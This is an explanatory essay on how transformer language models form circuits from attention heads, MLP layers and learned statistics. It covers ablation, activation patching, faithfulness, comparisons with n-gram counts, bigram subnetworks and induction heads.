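# How transformer language models combine attention heads, MLP layers and learned statistics into circuits

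## Attention heads, MLP layers and how a circuit is tested

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure. Training then adjusts the model's weights, which number in the billions in larger models, until its predictions fit a huge body of text. Nobody specifies the steps by which the model gets from a question to an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps from the weights and from the numbers the model computes as it runs. They usually explain the model in terms of circuits. A circuit is a group of the model's parts that together carry out one recognisable job, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence.

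*Understanding LLMs*, an introductory essay, describes circuits in language models that combine learned statistics with attention heads, which move information around, and MLP layers, which store it. It rejects both the common description of these models as "just statistics" and the comparison to an ordinary computer program. The essay's claim is about mechanisms, so it has to be checked against particular cases. Understanding those cases requires some knowledge of the parts and of the tests researchers run on them.

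### From three words to a prediction

A tokeniser splits the prompt "The cat sat" into tokens, the units a model reads and predicts. Each token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The tokeniser replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary, say 10, 35 and 800. The model uses these numbers to look up vectors in a table it learned in training. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and vectors of 1,000 numbers each, the table has 50 million entries. The row for "sat" is the same in every sentence, so at this stage its vector doesn't depend on the words before it.

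From here on the model keeps one vector for each token position, and researchers call this vector the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. A set of attention heads comes first, and each head copies information from earlier token positions to a later one. Then comes an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer), which transforms the vector at one position without looking at other positions. Neither part overwrites the stream. Each computes a new vector from the current one and adds it on, which is why Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call the residual stream a "running sum". At the position of "sat", after the last layer:

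final vector = embedding of "sat" + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The model then takes the dot product of this final vector with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is that token's score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the model predicts well, "on" gets a high probability, the program picks it, and the model runs again on "The cat sat on".

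The running sum has a useful consequence. The dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the logit splits into contributions, one from each part:

logit of "on" = contribution of the embedding + contribution of each head + contribution of each MLP layer

In an invented example, the embedding of "sat" contributes 1.5 to the logit of "on", one head contributes 0.5, one MLP layer 3.0 and another MLP layer -1.0, while everything else contributes nothing. The logit of "on" is then 4.0. If "down" has a logit of 3.0, the difference of 1 makes "on" *e* times as probable, or about 2.7 times. Researchers prefer to work with logits because each part adds a fixed amount to them, whereas its effect on a probability depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's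 probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

The split has to account for layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size before each part reads it and again before the final dot products. For any one prompt the scale factor is a single number, so the split still works once that number is known. A more serious limit is that the split counts only direct contributions. An early head may add nothing directly to the logit of "on" and still be essential, because a later MLP layer depends on what the head added to the stream.

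### Attention heads: where to look and what to copy

The standard account of a head comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a group at the AI company Anthropic. They rewrote the usual equations in an equivalent form that makes the head's two jobs visible. Let x_i be the residual stream at position i. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors:

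query: q_i = W_Q x_i

key: k_i = W_K x_i

value: v_i = W_V x_i

To decide where to look, the head compares the query at the current position i with the key at every position j up to and including i. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1:

A_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. To decide what to copy, the head averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix turns the average back into a vector of the stream's full length:

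output at i = W_O (sum over j of A_ij v_j)

An attention head might have queries at verbs that match the keys of nouns. In "The cat sat", its weights at "sat" might be 0.05 on "The", 0.90 on "cat" and 0.05 on "sat" itself. The vector the head adds at "sat" would come mostly from "cat", and every later layer could use that vector.

A head's query and key matrices affect only its attention weights, and its value and output matrices affect only the content it moves. Apart from the attention weight, a source position therefore sends the same content to every position that attends to it. Elhage and colleagues found that this separation can produce odd errors in attention-only models with a single layer. For example, one head may attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and make "mind" and "bay" more likely to come next, which gives "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". The head must also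 make "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely, because what it copies from "keep" does not depend on the current token.

The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to the usual textbook description, in which the model joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Each head reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so two heads can easily use separate parts of it and never interact. When they do interact, a later head forms its queries, keys or values from something an earlier head wrote. If the earlier head's output affects the queries or keys, it changes where the later head attends, and the pair can then do what neither could do alone.

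These results came from models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. The group acknowledged that it had had much less success with MLP layers. This is a large omission because MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

### MLP layers: patterns in, directions out

An MLP layer is a collection of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron has an input vector k_n and an output vector v_n. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

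output = sum over neurons n of f(k_n · x) v_n

where f is a function that lets positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero, or nearly so. The dot product measures how well the vector at this position matches the neuron's pattern. The better the match, the more of the neuron's fixed direction goes into the stream.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpreted this formula in a way that most later work on facts and arithmetic builds on. They treated the input vectors as keys and the output vectors as values, as in a database. (These are unrelated to the keys and values inside attention heads.) To see what the keys respond to, they took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and sampled ten neurons from each layer. For each neuron, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that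 activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows, with no particular word in common. Up to layer 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a repeated final word, and from layer 10 on more of them concerned meaning.

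The values fit the database picture less well. Geva and colleagues used each output vector to rank the vocabulary, then checked whether the top token was the one that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, and agreement rose to 3.5% in higher layers. That is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%, but the great majority of neurons still don't plainly predict the next word. Some do fit the picture. One neuron in layer 15 promotes "each", and 68% of the 50 texts that activate it most continue with "each", as in "bees and wasps resemble each".

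An MLP layer combines the outputs of many neurons rather than fetching a single entry. On a typical piece of text, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it, but resulted from adding their outputs together. The word "memory" therefore describes a single neuron fairly well but is misleading for the layer, whose output blends hundreds of small contributions. The study examined only the texts that activate each neuron most strongly, and a neuron may have other uses when it is less active.

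### What has changed since GPT-2

Many of the best-known circuits come from GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019. Its neurons work as in the formula above. Most recent open models, among them Llama, Gemma and Qwen, use gated neurons, which have two input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation of the most common type as

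activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish is a smooth version of the function that cuts off negative numbers. The second factor can be negative, so the same neuron may add its output direction to the stream on one prompt and subtract it on another. Otherwise little changes. The neuron still reads the stream and still adds a multiple of one fixed direction. In 12 such models Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend to strengthen the direction they detect, while neurons in later layers tend more towards weakening it.

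The other, larger change is the mixture-of-experts design, which replaces one MLP layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) reports that the ten top-ranked models with disclosed architectures all use this design. The chosen experts add their outputs to the residual stream as any MLP layer does, so the stream is still a running sum and a logit can still be split into contributions. But the router's choice also depends on the stream, so analysts have to allow for the possibility that an experiment that changes the stream will change which experts run.

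*RouterInterp* (2026) confirmed that a single expert in a mixture-of-experts model serves many unrelated purposes, although the word "expert" suggests one topic each. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* found more order in the sequence of experts a token passes through than in any one of them. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), neurons inside the experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary MLP layers do, and the difference grows as the router picks a smaller share of the experts. Mixture-of-experts models may turn out to be easier to analyze at the level of neurons, though most detailed circuits so far come from models without experts.

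### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the next verb needing to be plural. The model often represents a feature as a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that strengthening or weakening a feature should change the model's behaviour to match. Features need not correspond to individual neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis, which would explain this, is that a model stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions exactly at right angles to one another, but for far more that are approximately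 so, and the interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. Researchers still dispute whether superposition is why neurons in large language models are polysemantic.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. The components may be heads, whole MLP layers, single neurons or features, and a connection between two of them means that one uses what the other wrote. Some circuits are meant to cover a task, in practice a collection of similar prompts, while others describe a single prompt. For single prompts, researchers often replace the MLP layers with transcoders, which are trained to approximate the layers' output using a few active features. They then draw an attribution graph showing which features influenced which.

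A proposed circuit is a hypothesis. Researchers can draw a diagram connecting any set of components, and an attention head that attends to the right word may have no effect on the model's answer. They therefore test the circuit by intervening on the model and observing what changes.

### Ablation

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. If the model then fails at the task, the component mattered, but the result also depends on the replacement value. Zero has no special meaning inside a model, and if a component's output is never near zero, setting it to zero may give later layers an input unlike any in training. The failure is then little evidence about the component's role in the task. An average is a milder replacement, though Heimersheim and Nanda call it only "slightly more principled".

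Even a clean ablation does not show what the component does. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the activations encode that the text is English, that it is a statement about a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. A component that handles any of these will look important.

Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because some models contain backup components that become active when the main one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit would lower the logit by only 0.3.

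### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt, and the choice of prompt determines which information the test isolates. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the basic experiment, which uses two prompts and three runs. The model first runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. It then runs on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". In a third run, again on the Colosseum prompt, the researcher overwrites one activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

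The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". Suppose it is +4 in the first run, -4 in the second and +2 in the third. The patch has then moved the difference by 6 of the 8 points that separate the two prompts. The subtraction cancels any effect that raises both logits equally, such as that of a component that only detects that a place name should follow. This helps when the question is how the model tells the landmarks apart, but it also means that patching traces only what differs between the prompts. Swapping in the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate the model's representation of language but not of landmarks.

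The result of a test also depends on the direction in which activations are copied. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish copying a working activation into a failing run, which tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, from copying a failing activation into a working run, which tests whether it is necessary. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the two together raises the logit of "Prize". If the failing prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's activation is enough to bring "Prize" back. Restoring the head's output does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing, so a researcher who ran only this test would leave the head out of the circuit. The opposite test finds both components, because corrupting either one breaks the answer.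 When two heads are interchangeable because one backs up the other, corrupting one changes little, but restoring either is enough to recover the behaviour.

When researchers patch components one at a time and assemble the results into a mechanism, they can miss interactions, which are effects that appear only when two components change together. For example, patching a head might move the logit difference by 0.5, but by a different amount if an earlier head had also changed. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculated how much single patches leave undetermined in an idealised case because of such interactions. They treated the logit difference as an unknown polynomial, up to cubic terms, in the outputs of two heads, where the first head affects the second linearly. The polynomial has 10 free coefficients. Patching one head at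 a time moves the pair of outputs along only two straight lines, which fixes 7 combinations of the coefficients and leaves 3, or 30%, undetermined. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and single patches fix 16 combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

Real models are less extreme. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches always detected the interactions that Kadu and colleagues tested for at least slightly, but in 171 of those runs the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible when both sites changed at once. For one link in a much-studied GPT-2 small circuit, they then measured how much a change in the earlier head altered the later head's effect, and the median was 2.62% of that effect's typical size. The shortcut therefore did little harm there, though they call the result exploratory, and other circuits would need the joint test before anyone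 could assume the same of them.

### Faithfulness

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test it as a whole by ablating everything else. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour on a task that remains when only the circuit is left working:

faithfulness = (circuit alone - everything ablated) / (full model - everything ablated)

Subtracting the fully ablated model's score avoids crediting the circuit with a score the model would reach with no working parts. If the full model scores 1.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit alone 0.968, faithfulness is (0.968 - 0.2) / (1.0 - 0.2) = 0.96.

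Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, report this same value, 0.96, for a circuit in Llama3-8B that does simple arithmetic. (The 0.2 and the 0.968 above are invented to match.) Their score is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. They used only prompts that the model answers correctly, so the full model always scores 1.0. Whenever the circuit scores below 1.0 on a prompt, some other token has a higher logit than the correct answer, so 0.96 is not the share of sums the circuit gets right. The ablation also replaced each component outside the circuit with its average over arithmetic prompts. That average retains what all such prompts share, such as the fact that a number should come next, so the circuit has to account only for what differs from one sum to another.

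Arora and colleagues also run the test in reverse, by ablating the circuit, leaving the rest of the model working and putting the result through the same formula. They call this measure completeness, and a perfect circuit scores 0. If the rest of the model still scored 0.6 in the example above, completeness would be (0.6 - 0.2) / (1.0 - 0.2) = 0.5. Half the behaviour would survive without the circuit, so the model must have another way of producing it. A high faithfulness score cannot rule this out, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that many different circuits may have the same faithfulness score. The score also depends on how the ablation is done, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that some methods gave values above 100% or below 0%.

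A circuit's size also matters, because the entire model is a perfectly faithful circuit but explains nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda would prefer a circuit that recovers 80% of the performance with 1% of the components to one that recovers 90% with 10%. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour, and that few are small, necessary and sufficient at once.

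## How far counts of word sequences predict what a model says

The best-known version of the claim that language models are "just statistics" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". They call such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means that chance plays a part.

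The linguist Emily Bender still defends the argument in a set of slides (Bender, 2026). In her view, language pairs forms with meanings, but language models learn to predict strings and so receive only the forms. She concludes that a learner given only forms, however intelligent, learns only patterns in form.

People who call a model "just statistics" may mean any of three things. The training reading is that developers made the model by fitting it to the statistics of text. The look-up reading is that the finished model retrieves or recombines sequences it stored in training. The shallow-rules reading is that the model applies only shallow associations, such as which words tend to appear together. *Stochastic Parrots* contains a version of each. Its point that training data are only form belongs to the training reading, and its image of a model stitching sequences together belongs to the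 look-up reading. For the shallow-rules reading, the paper cites studies that removed "spurious cues" from tests of language understanding, as evidence that models had been exploiting those cues.

The paper also argues that a language model's text cannot rest on any model of the world or of the reader's mind, partly because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That inference needs separate evidence, because training rewards a good prediction however the model computes it. A model could predict what follows "12 + 7 =" because it stored that sum or because it can add, and the training objective alone doesn't show which.

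Bender, Gebru and colleagues distinguish transformers from n-gram models, an older kind of language model that predicts from counts of word sequences. They note that n-gram models usually use five preceding words or fewer, while transformers use far longer contexts and can produce text that seems coherent over whole paragraphs. An n-gram model is still a useful baseline because it works purely by look-up. If counts of short sequences predicted all of a transformer's output, there would be little left to explain with circuits.

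### Predicting a transformer from counts

An n-gram model estimates the next token by division:

probability of "slept" after "the tired dog" = count of "the tired dog slept" / count of "the tired dog" followed by any token

Suppose the training text contained "the tired dog" 40 times, and "slept" came next in 10 of them. The probability of "slept" after that phrase would be 0.25. But long sequences rarely repeat. A vocabulary of 32,678 tokens allows about 4 × 10^31 different sequences of seven tokens, and a training text of 480 million tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of them. The usual remedy is backoff, which shortens the context from the left until what remains occurs in the training text.

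Those two figures come from *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024), which tried a more flexible set of rules. Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and one with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia. Each rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any single token. These options loosely imitate an attention head, which may attend to a token, ignore it or treat many different tokens alike.

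One story that the model had not seen in training contains the words "Roxy loved to climb". After "to", the transformer's top prediction was "play". The rule that came closest to its probabilities kept the full stop before the name, put a wildcard in place of the name, and kept "loved to":

probability of "play" = count of ". * loved to play" / count of ". * loved to" followed by any token

The rule therefore pools every sentence in the training text that starts with any single token followed by "loved to", regardless of the character. Its top prediction was also "play". But even the closest rule can have a different top prediction from the transformer. Slightly later, after "She", the transformer's top prediction was "would", while the closest rule, which used the context "loved to climb * She", gave "climb", the word that came next in the story.

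The table gives the share of predictions on unseen text where the rule and the transformer had the same top token. All the rules could use up to seven tokens of context.

| Rule | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One backoff rule, fixed in advance | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best unbroken run of recent tokens, picked afterwards | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Best rule that may also drop tokens, picked afterwards | 71.2% | 59.0% |
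| Best rule that may also use wildcards, picked afterwards | 78.9% | 67.7% |

People quote the figures of 79% and 68% in the last row, but these depend heavily on the rule being "picked afterwards". For every prediction, Nguyen compared the transformer's probabilities with those of all the rules and chose the rule that matched best. The method doesn't predict which rule will apply, so somebody who had only the counts and the prompt would have to choose a rule without seeing the transformer's probabilities. The only rule in the table chosen that way scores more than 20 points lower on both datasets. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls the result "descriptive" rather than "explanatory".

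A match can also be uninformative if there are enough rules to choose from. If each token in the vocabulary had its own rule giving it a probability of 1, some rule would agree with the transformer every time. Nguyen raises this objection and answers it by comparing whole distributions, using half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This equals the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Rules that are certain of one token would do badly on this measure whenever the transformer gave substantial probability to two or more tokens. Nguyen's rules did better as the set grew richer, with the average distance on TinyStories falling from 0.466 for the fixed backoff rule to 0.274 for the best rule of any kind. The agreement is therefore real, but more than a quarter of the probability is still in the wrong place on TinyStories, and 39%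 is on Wikipedia.

One of Nguyen's findings helps predict when a rule will work. Nguyen trained five copies of the TinyStories model on the same stories in different orders and compared them on about 6,000 seven-token contexts. Where the five copies gave similar probabilities, some n-gram rule usually described them well, even if the context was rare in the training text. Where they differed, no fixed rule could fit them all. Agreement between copies therefore indicates that some rule will fit, but not which one. Identifying the rule would require an account of the model's mechanism.

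Among the models Nguyen tested, which ranged from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, larger models predicted the text better, but the share of predictions that one of these rules could match hardly changed. Nguyen doubts, however, that rules about individual tokens could capture how a state-of-the-art model responds to a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. The rules also leave out statistics computed from the prompt itself, which induction heads use.

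### The order in which models learn word sequences

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) looked for one formula that would cover all of a model's predictions at a given moment in its training, rather than choosing a new rule for each prediction. They studied 1,418 model instances with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most of the instances were checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Most of the models were transformers, but some were Mamba and RWKV models, which have different architectures.

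For each instance they fitted a linear regression with three predictors:

log probability of a word = a + b₁ × log frequency + b₂ × log 5-gram probability + b₃ × similarity to the context

Frequency is how common the word is in a large body of text. The 5-gram probability comes from counts of five-word sequences, or of shorter ones where the full sequence is missing. Similarity is how close the word's vector is to the average vector of the words before it, using vectors from a separate, much simpler system. The four numbers a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the same for every word but differ from one checkpoint to the next.

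The formula explained the most variance in the log probabilities early in training, when word frequency has its strongest influence and the model is still a poor one. This peak was between 86% and 98%, depending on the model. The fit then dropped sharply as the influence of frequency declined, but after the first steps of training it never went below 50%, even in the largest models. It was almost as good on words that Michaelov and colleagues had kept out of the fitting. Accounting for half the variation in a 12-billion-parameter model with a fixed, three-ingredient formula is still a substantial result.

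During training, models pass through the stages in the same order. Their probabilities first resemble word frequencies, then come closest to counts of two-word sequences, then three, and so on up to five, the longest that Michaelov and colleagues tested. As the match with longer sequences improves, the match with shorter ones gets worse, especially in large models. Word frequency still has some influence at the end of training, when models give common words more probability than the counts of five-word sequences justify.

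The results from the largest models are evidence against the strict form of the shallow-rules reading. Their fit to the formula fell the most, and by the last phase they were already doing better than smaller models on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues infer that these models probably use more complex cues as well. But sequences longer than five words or better measures of similarity might account for some of the unexplained half.

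Mamba and RWKV went through the same phases, though neither has a transformer's attention heads. When Michaelov and colleagues trained small models of all three architectures on the same text in the same order, the models' log probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards. The resemblance to n-gram counts therefore seems to come from the task of predicting text, and it is little evidence of which parts of a transformer produce it. Any good predictor, however it works, will agree with the counts much of the time, because a word that has often followed a phrase is likely to follow it again.

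The choice of test sentences limits the result further. Michaelov and colleagues took words from single sentences on the web, with no earlier paragraph for context, and excluded any sentence with a capitalised word after the first. That removes nearly all names of people and places, along with the word "I". Nguyen's stories do have names and are longer, but they use the simple language of a small child's picture book. In ordinary prose, grammar and stock phrases are often enough to predict the next word, and only a few words require a calculation or the recall of a particular fact. If one word in a hundred did, a model could get all of them right or all of them wrong with little effect on the percentages above, which are averages over thousands of words. Most circuit research is about these words, such as the country a landmark is in or the sum of two numbers. Both studies also used models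 trained only to predict text, without the further training that makes a model answer questions and follow instructions.

### Where the model stores its counts

Svete and Cotterell (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that for any n-gram model, there is a transformer that gives every string exactly the same probability as that model does. Three heads are enough for a 4-gram model, with each head attending to one of the three preceding tokens. The proof assumes a type of attention that can ignore a token completely, whereas the softmax in ordinary transformers always gives every token some attention. Svete and Cotterell also chose the transformer's weights themselves, so the proof doesn't show what training produces.

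For the simplest case, the bigram, there is evidence from trained models. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. In *The cat sat*, it would use only "sat". Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to about a billion parameters for a small set of weights that makes bigram predictions when all the others are zero. They left the model's own weights as they were and learned a mask, with one value per weight, that decides whether to keep it. The search minimised

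cross-entropy between bigram probabilities and the masked model's probabilities + λ × share of weights kept

Cross-entropy is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match, and a larger λ makes the search keep fewer weights. The search always kept the embedding table, the output vectors and the normalisation weights.

Every model contained such a subnetwork. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with just 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings had a correlation of 0.959 with a true bigram model in how improbable they rated the actual next token, compared with only 0.632 for the full model. In small and large models alike, allowing more weights raised the correlation only up to about 10 million weights, so bigrams take up a smaller fraction of larger models.

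The first MLP layer holds more of the subnetwork's weights than any other part. In Pythia 1B, by the end of training, 82% of the subnetwork's weights are in MLP layers and the rest are in attention layers. Within the attention layers, most are in the matrices that determine what a head copies, rather than those that determine which tokens it attends to. This makes sense, because a bigram prediction depends only on the current token.

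Chang and Bergen also measured what the first layer does to the residual stream. They fitted one linear map from each layer's vectors back to the embeddings of the current tokens and another forward to the final vectors, which the model uses to predict the next token, and calculated how far each map rotated the vectors. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the typical rotation back to the current token from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the rotation forward to the next token from 71 to 46 degrees. After one layer, the stream has therefore moved partway from representing "sat" to representing what tends to follow it. The bigram subnetworks reproduced this rotation, while random subnetworks of the same size and layout did so far less or not at all.

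A search through a billion weights might find a bigram subnetwork that the model doesn't use. Chang and Bergen found subnetworks that correlated somewhat with bigrams even in a model with random weights, though less strongly than in trained models. Ablation provides better evidence that the model uses the subnetwork. When they removed it from a trained model, the model produced incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token. Removing a random subnetwork of the same size had almost no effect. They also searched for the few weights that best preserve all of the model's predictions, without selecting for bigrams. In Pythia 1B, this search kept 0.93% of the weights, which included 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

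Despite the ablation result, the full model does not mostly make bigram predictions, since its correlation with them is much too low. A more plausible explanation for the result is that later layers build on what the first layer writes, and fail when it is missing or garbled. The subnetwork's history during training fits this explanation. In Pythia 1B, the subnetwork was most compact around step 4,000, more than two thousand steps after the full model's predictions had been closest to bigrams. It was still there at the last checkpoint, step 143,000, though matching bigram predictions well by then took more weights. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model had partly adapted those weights to more refined predictions.

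Some single neurons appear to respond to longer word sequences. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found neurons in the OPT family of models that, according to Michaelov and colleagues' summary, appear to respond only to a limited number of specific n-grams. Larger models have more of them. Geva and colleagues found what looks like a simple example in their Wikipedia model, a neuron for text ending in "substitutes". In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues describe another group, token frequency neurons, which they think influence how certain the model is of its prediction.

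The two studies differ on where the model turns a token into a prediction of the next one. Voita and colleagues found neurons in all layers that respond to a particular token and promote the tokens likely to follow it, while Chang and Bergen found most of this change in the first layer. Both could be right if the first layer makes a rough prediction from the current token and neurons in later layers adjust it, but neither study tested that directly.

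## Induction heads: continuing a pattern from earlier in the prompt

A language model can usually complete a surname the second time it appears in a prompt, even if the name never appeared in the training text and counts of word sequences from that text are therefore no help. The best-understood mechanism for this is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021 in their two-layer attention-only models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported them in models of many sizes and proposed that they might account for most in-context learning.

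### How two heads copy a pattern

Suppose a prompt contains the invented words "dax mip lorp", each a single token, and ends with a second "dax". An induction circuit predicts "mip" in two steps.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At "mip", it copies information about "dax", so the residual stream there encodes both the token "mip" and the label "preceded by dax". The same head labels "lorp" as preceded by "mip".

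In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the final token, "dax", and compares it with keys computed from these labels. Only the key at "mip" matches. If that match scores 10 and the other 99 positions score 0, softmax gives "mip" 99.6% of the attention. The head then copies "mip" to the last position, which raises the logit for "mip".

The circuit needs two layers because of what a key can contain. In the first layer, the key at "mip" depends only on "mip" and its position. It is the same whatever word came before, so a query for "dax" has nothing to match. Some head has to bring "dax" over first, and heads in the same layer cannot use one another's output. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the keys:

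new key at position j = s × k_j + (1 - s) × k_(j-1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. Every key can now include the preceding token without help from another head. One-layer models, which otherwise make little use of distant context, became much better at it after this change, and deeper models improved earlier in training. There is also a proof, in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024), that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be.

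Nothing in the two steps depends on what the words mean or on whether they have ever occurred together. The weights encode a comparison between the identities of two tokens, and it works for any token. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on random tokens. It must attend to the token that induction would predict, and it must raise that token's logit. The usual test for the attention part is to run the model on a random sequence, often 50 tokens long, followed by the same sequence again:

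prefix-matching score = average attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^235 such sequences, so the model cannot have stored the answers. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) ran this kind of test on eight small models in *Reading Without a Reader*, and the best head in each scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Only the order of the tokens is new, since the tokens themselves must be in the vocabulary and have embeddings from training.

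### How the heads form

Induction heads appear suddenly during training. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, they formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, except in one-layer models, which never formed any. Over the same period, the models became much better at using context. Olsson and colleagues measured this by subtracting the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token. This difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the actual token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

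In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models were better after the transition at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs", so the models predicted it again. This kind of copying improves predictions on average but causes errors when a text breaks its earlier pattern.

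The timing depends on how much text the model sees at each update. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula:

training tokens before the heads form ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Here B is the number of sequences in each update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million training tokens when B is 16 and about 410 million when B is 512. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. The earlier work's range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore probably reflects its training settings more than a general property of transformers.

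Whether induction heads form depends on the statistics of the training text. Aoyama and colleagues found none in models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, or on text in which only 30% of the sequences contained a repeated pair of adjacent tokens. Experiments with artificial languages suggested that formation depends on how often a pair recurs within a sequence and how reliably a token is followed by the same token when it recurs. A model that forms these heads can then apply the rule they implement to sequences outside its training text.

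Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out how training builds the circuit in a much simpler model. It has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers. Each prompt lists pairs of items and labels, then repeats one item, and the model has to give its label. They proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent directions, however many weights there are. (The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that the data favour no direction, and that each update averages over every possible prompt.) In their experiments, just three of the 19 became large, and these match the steps of the circuit:

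- each label attends to the item before it
- the repeated item attends to the label that carries the matching item
- the output layer reads off that label

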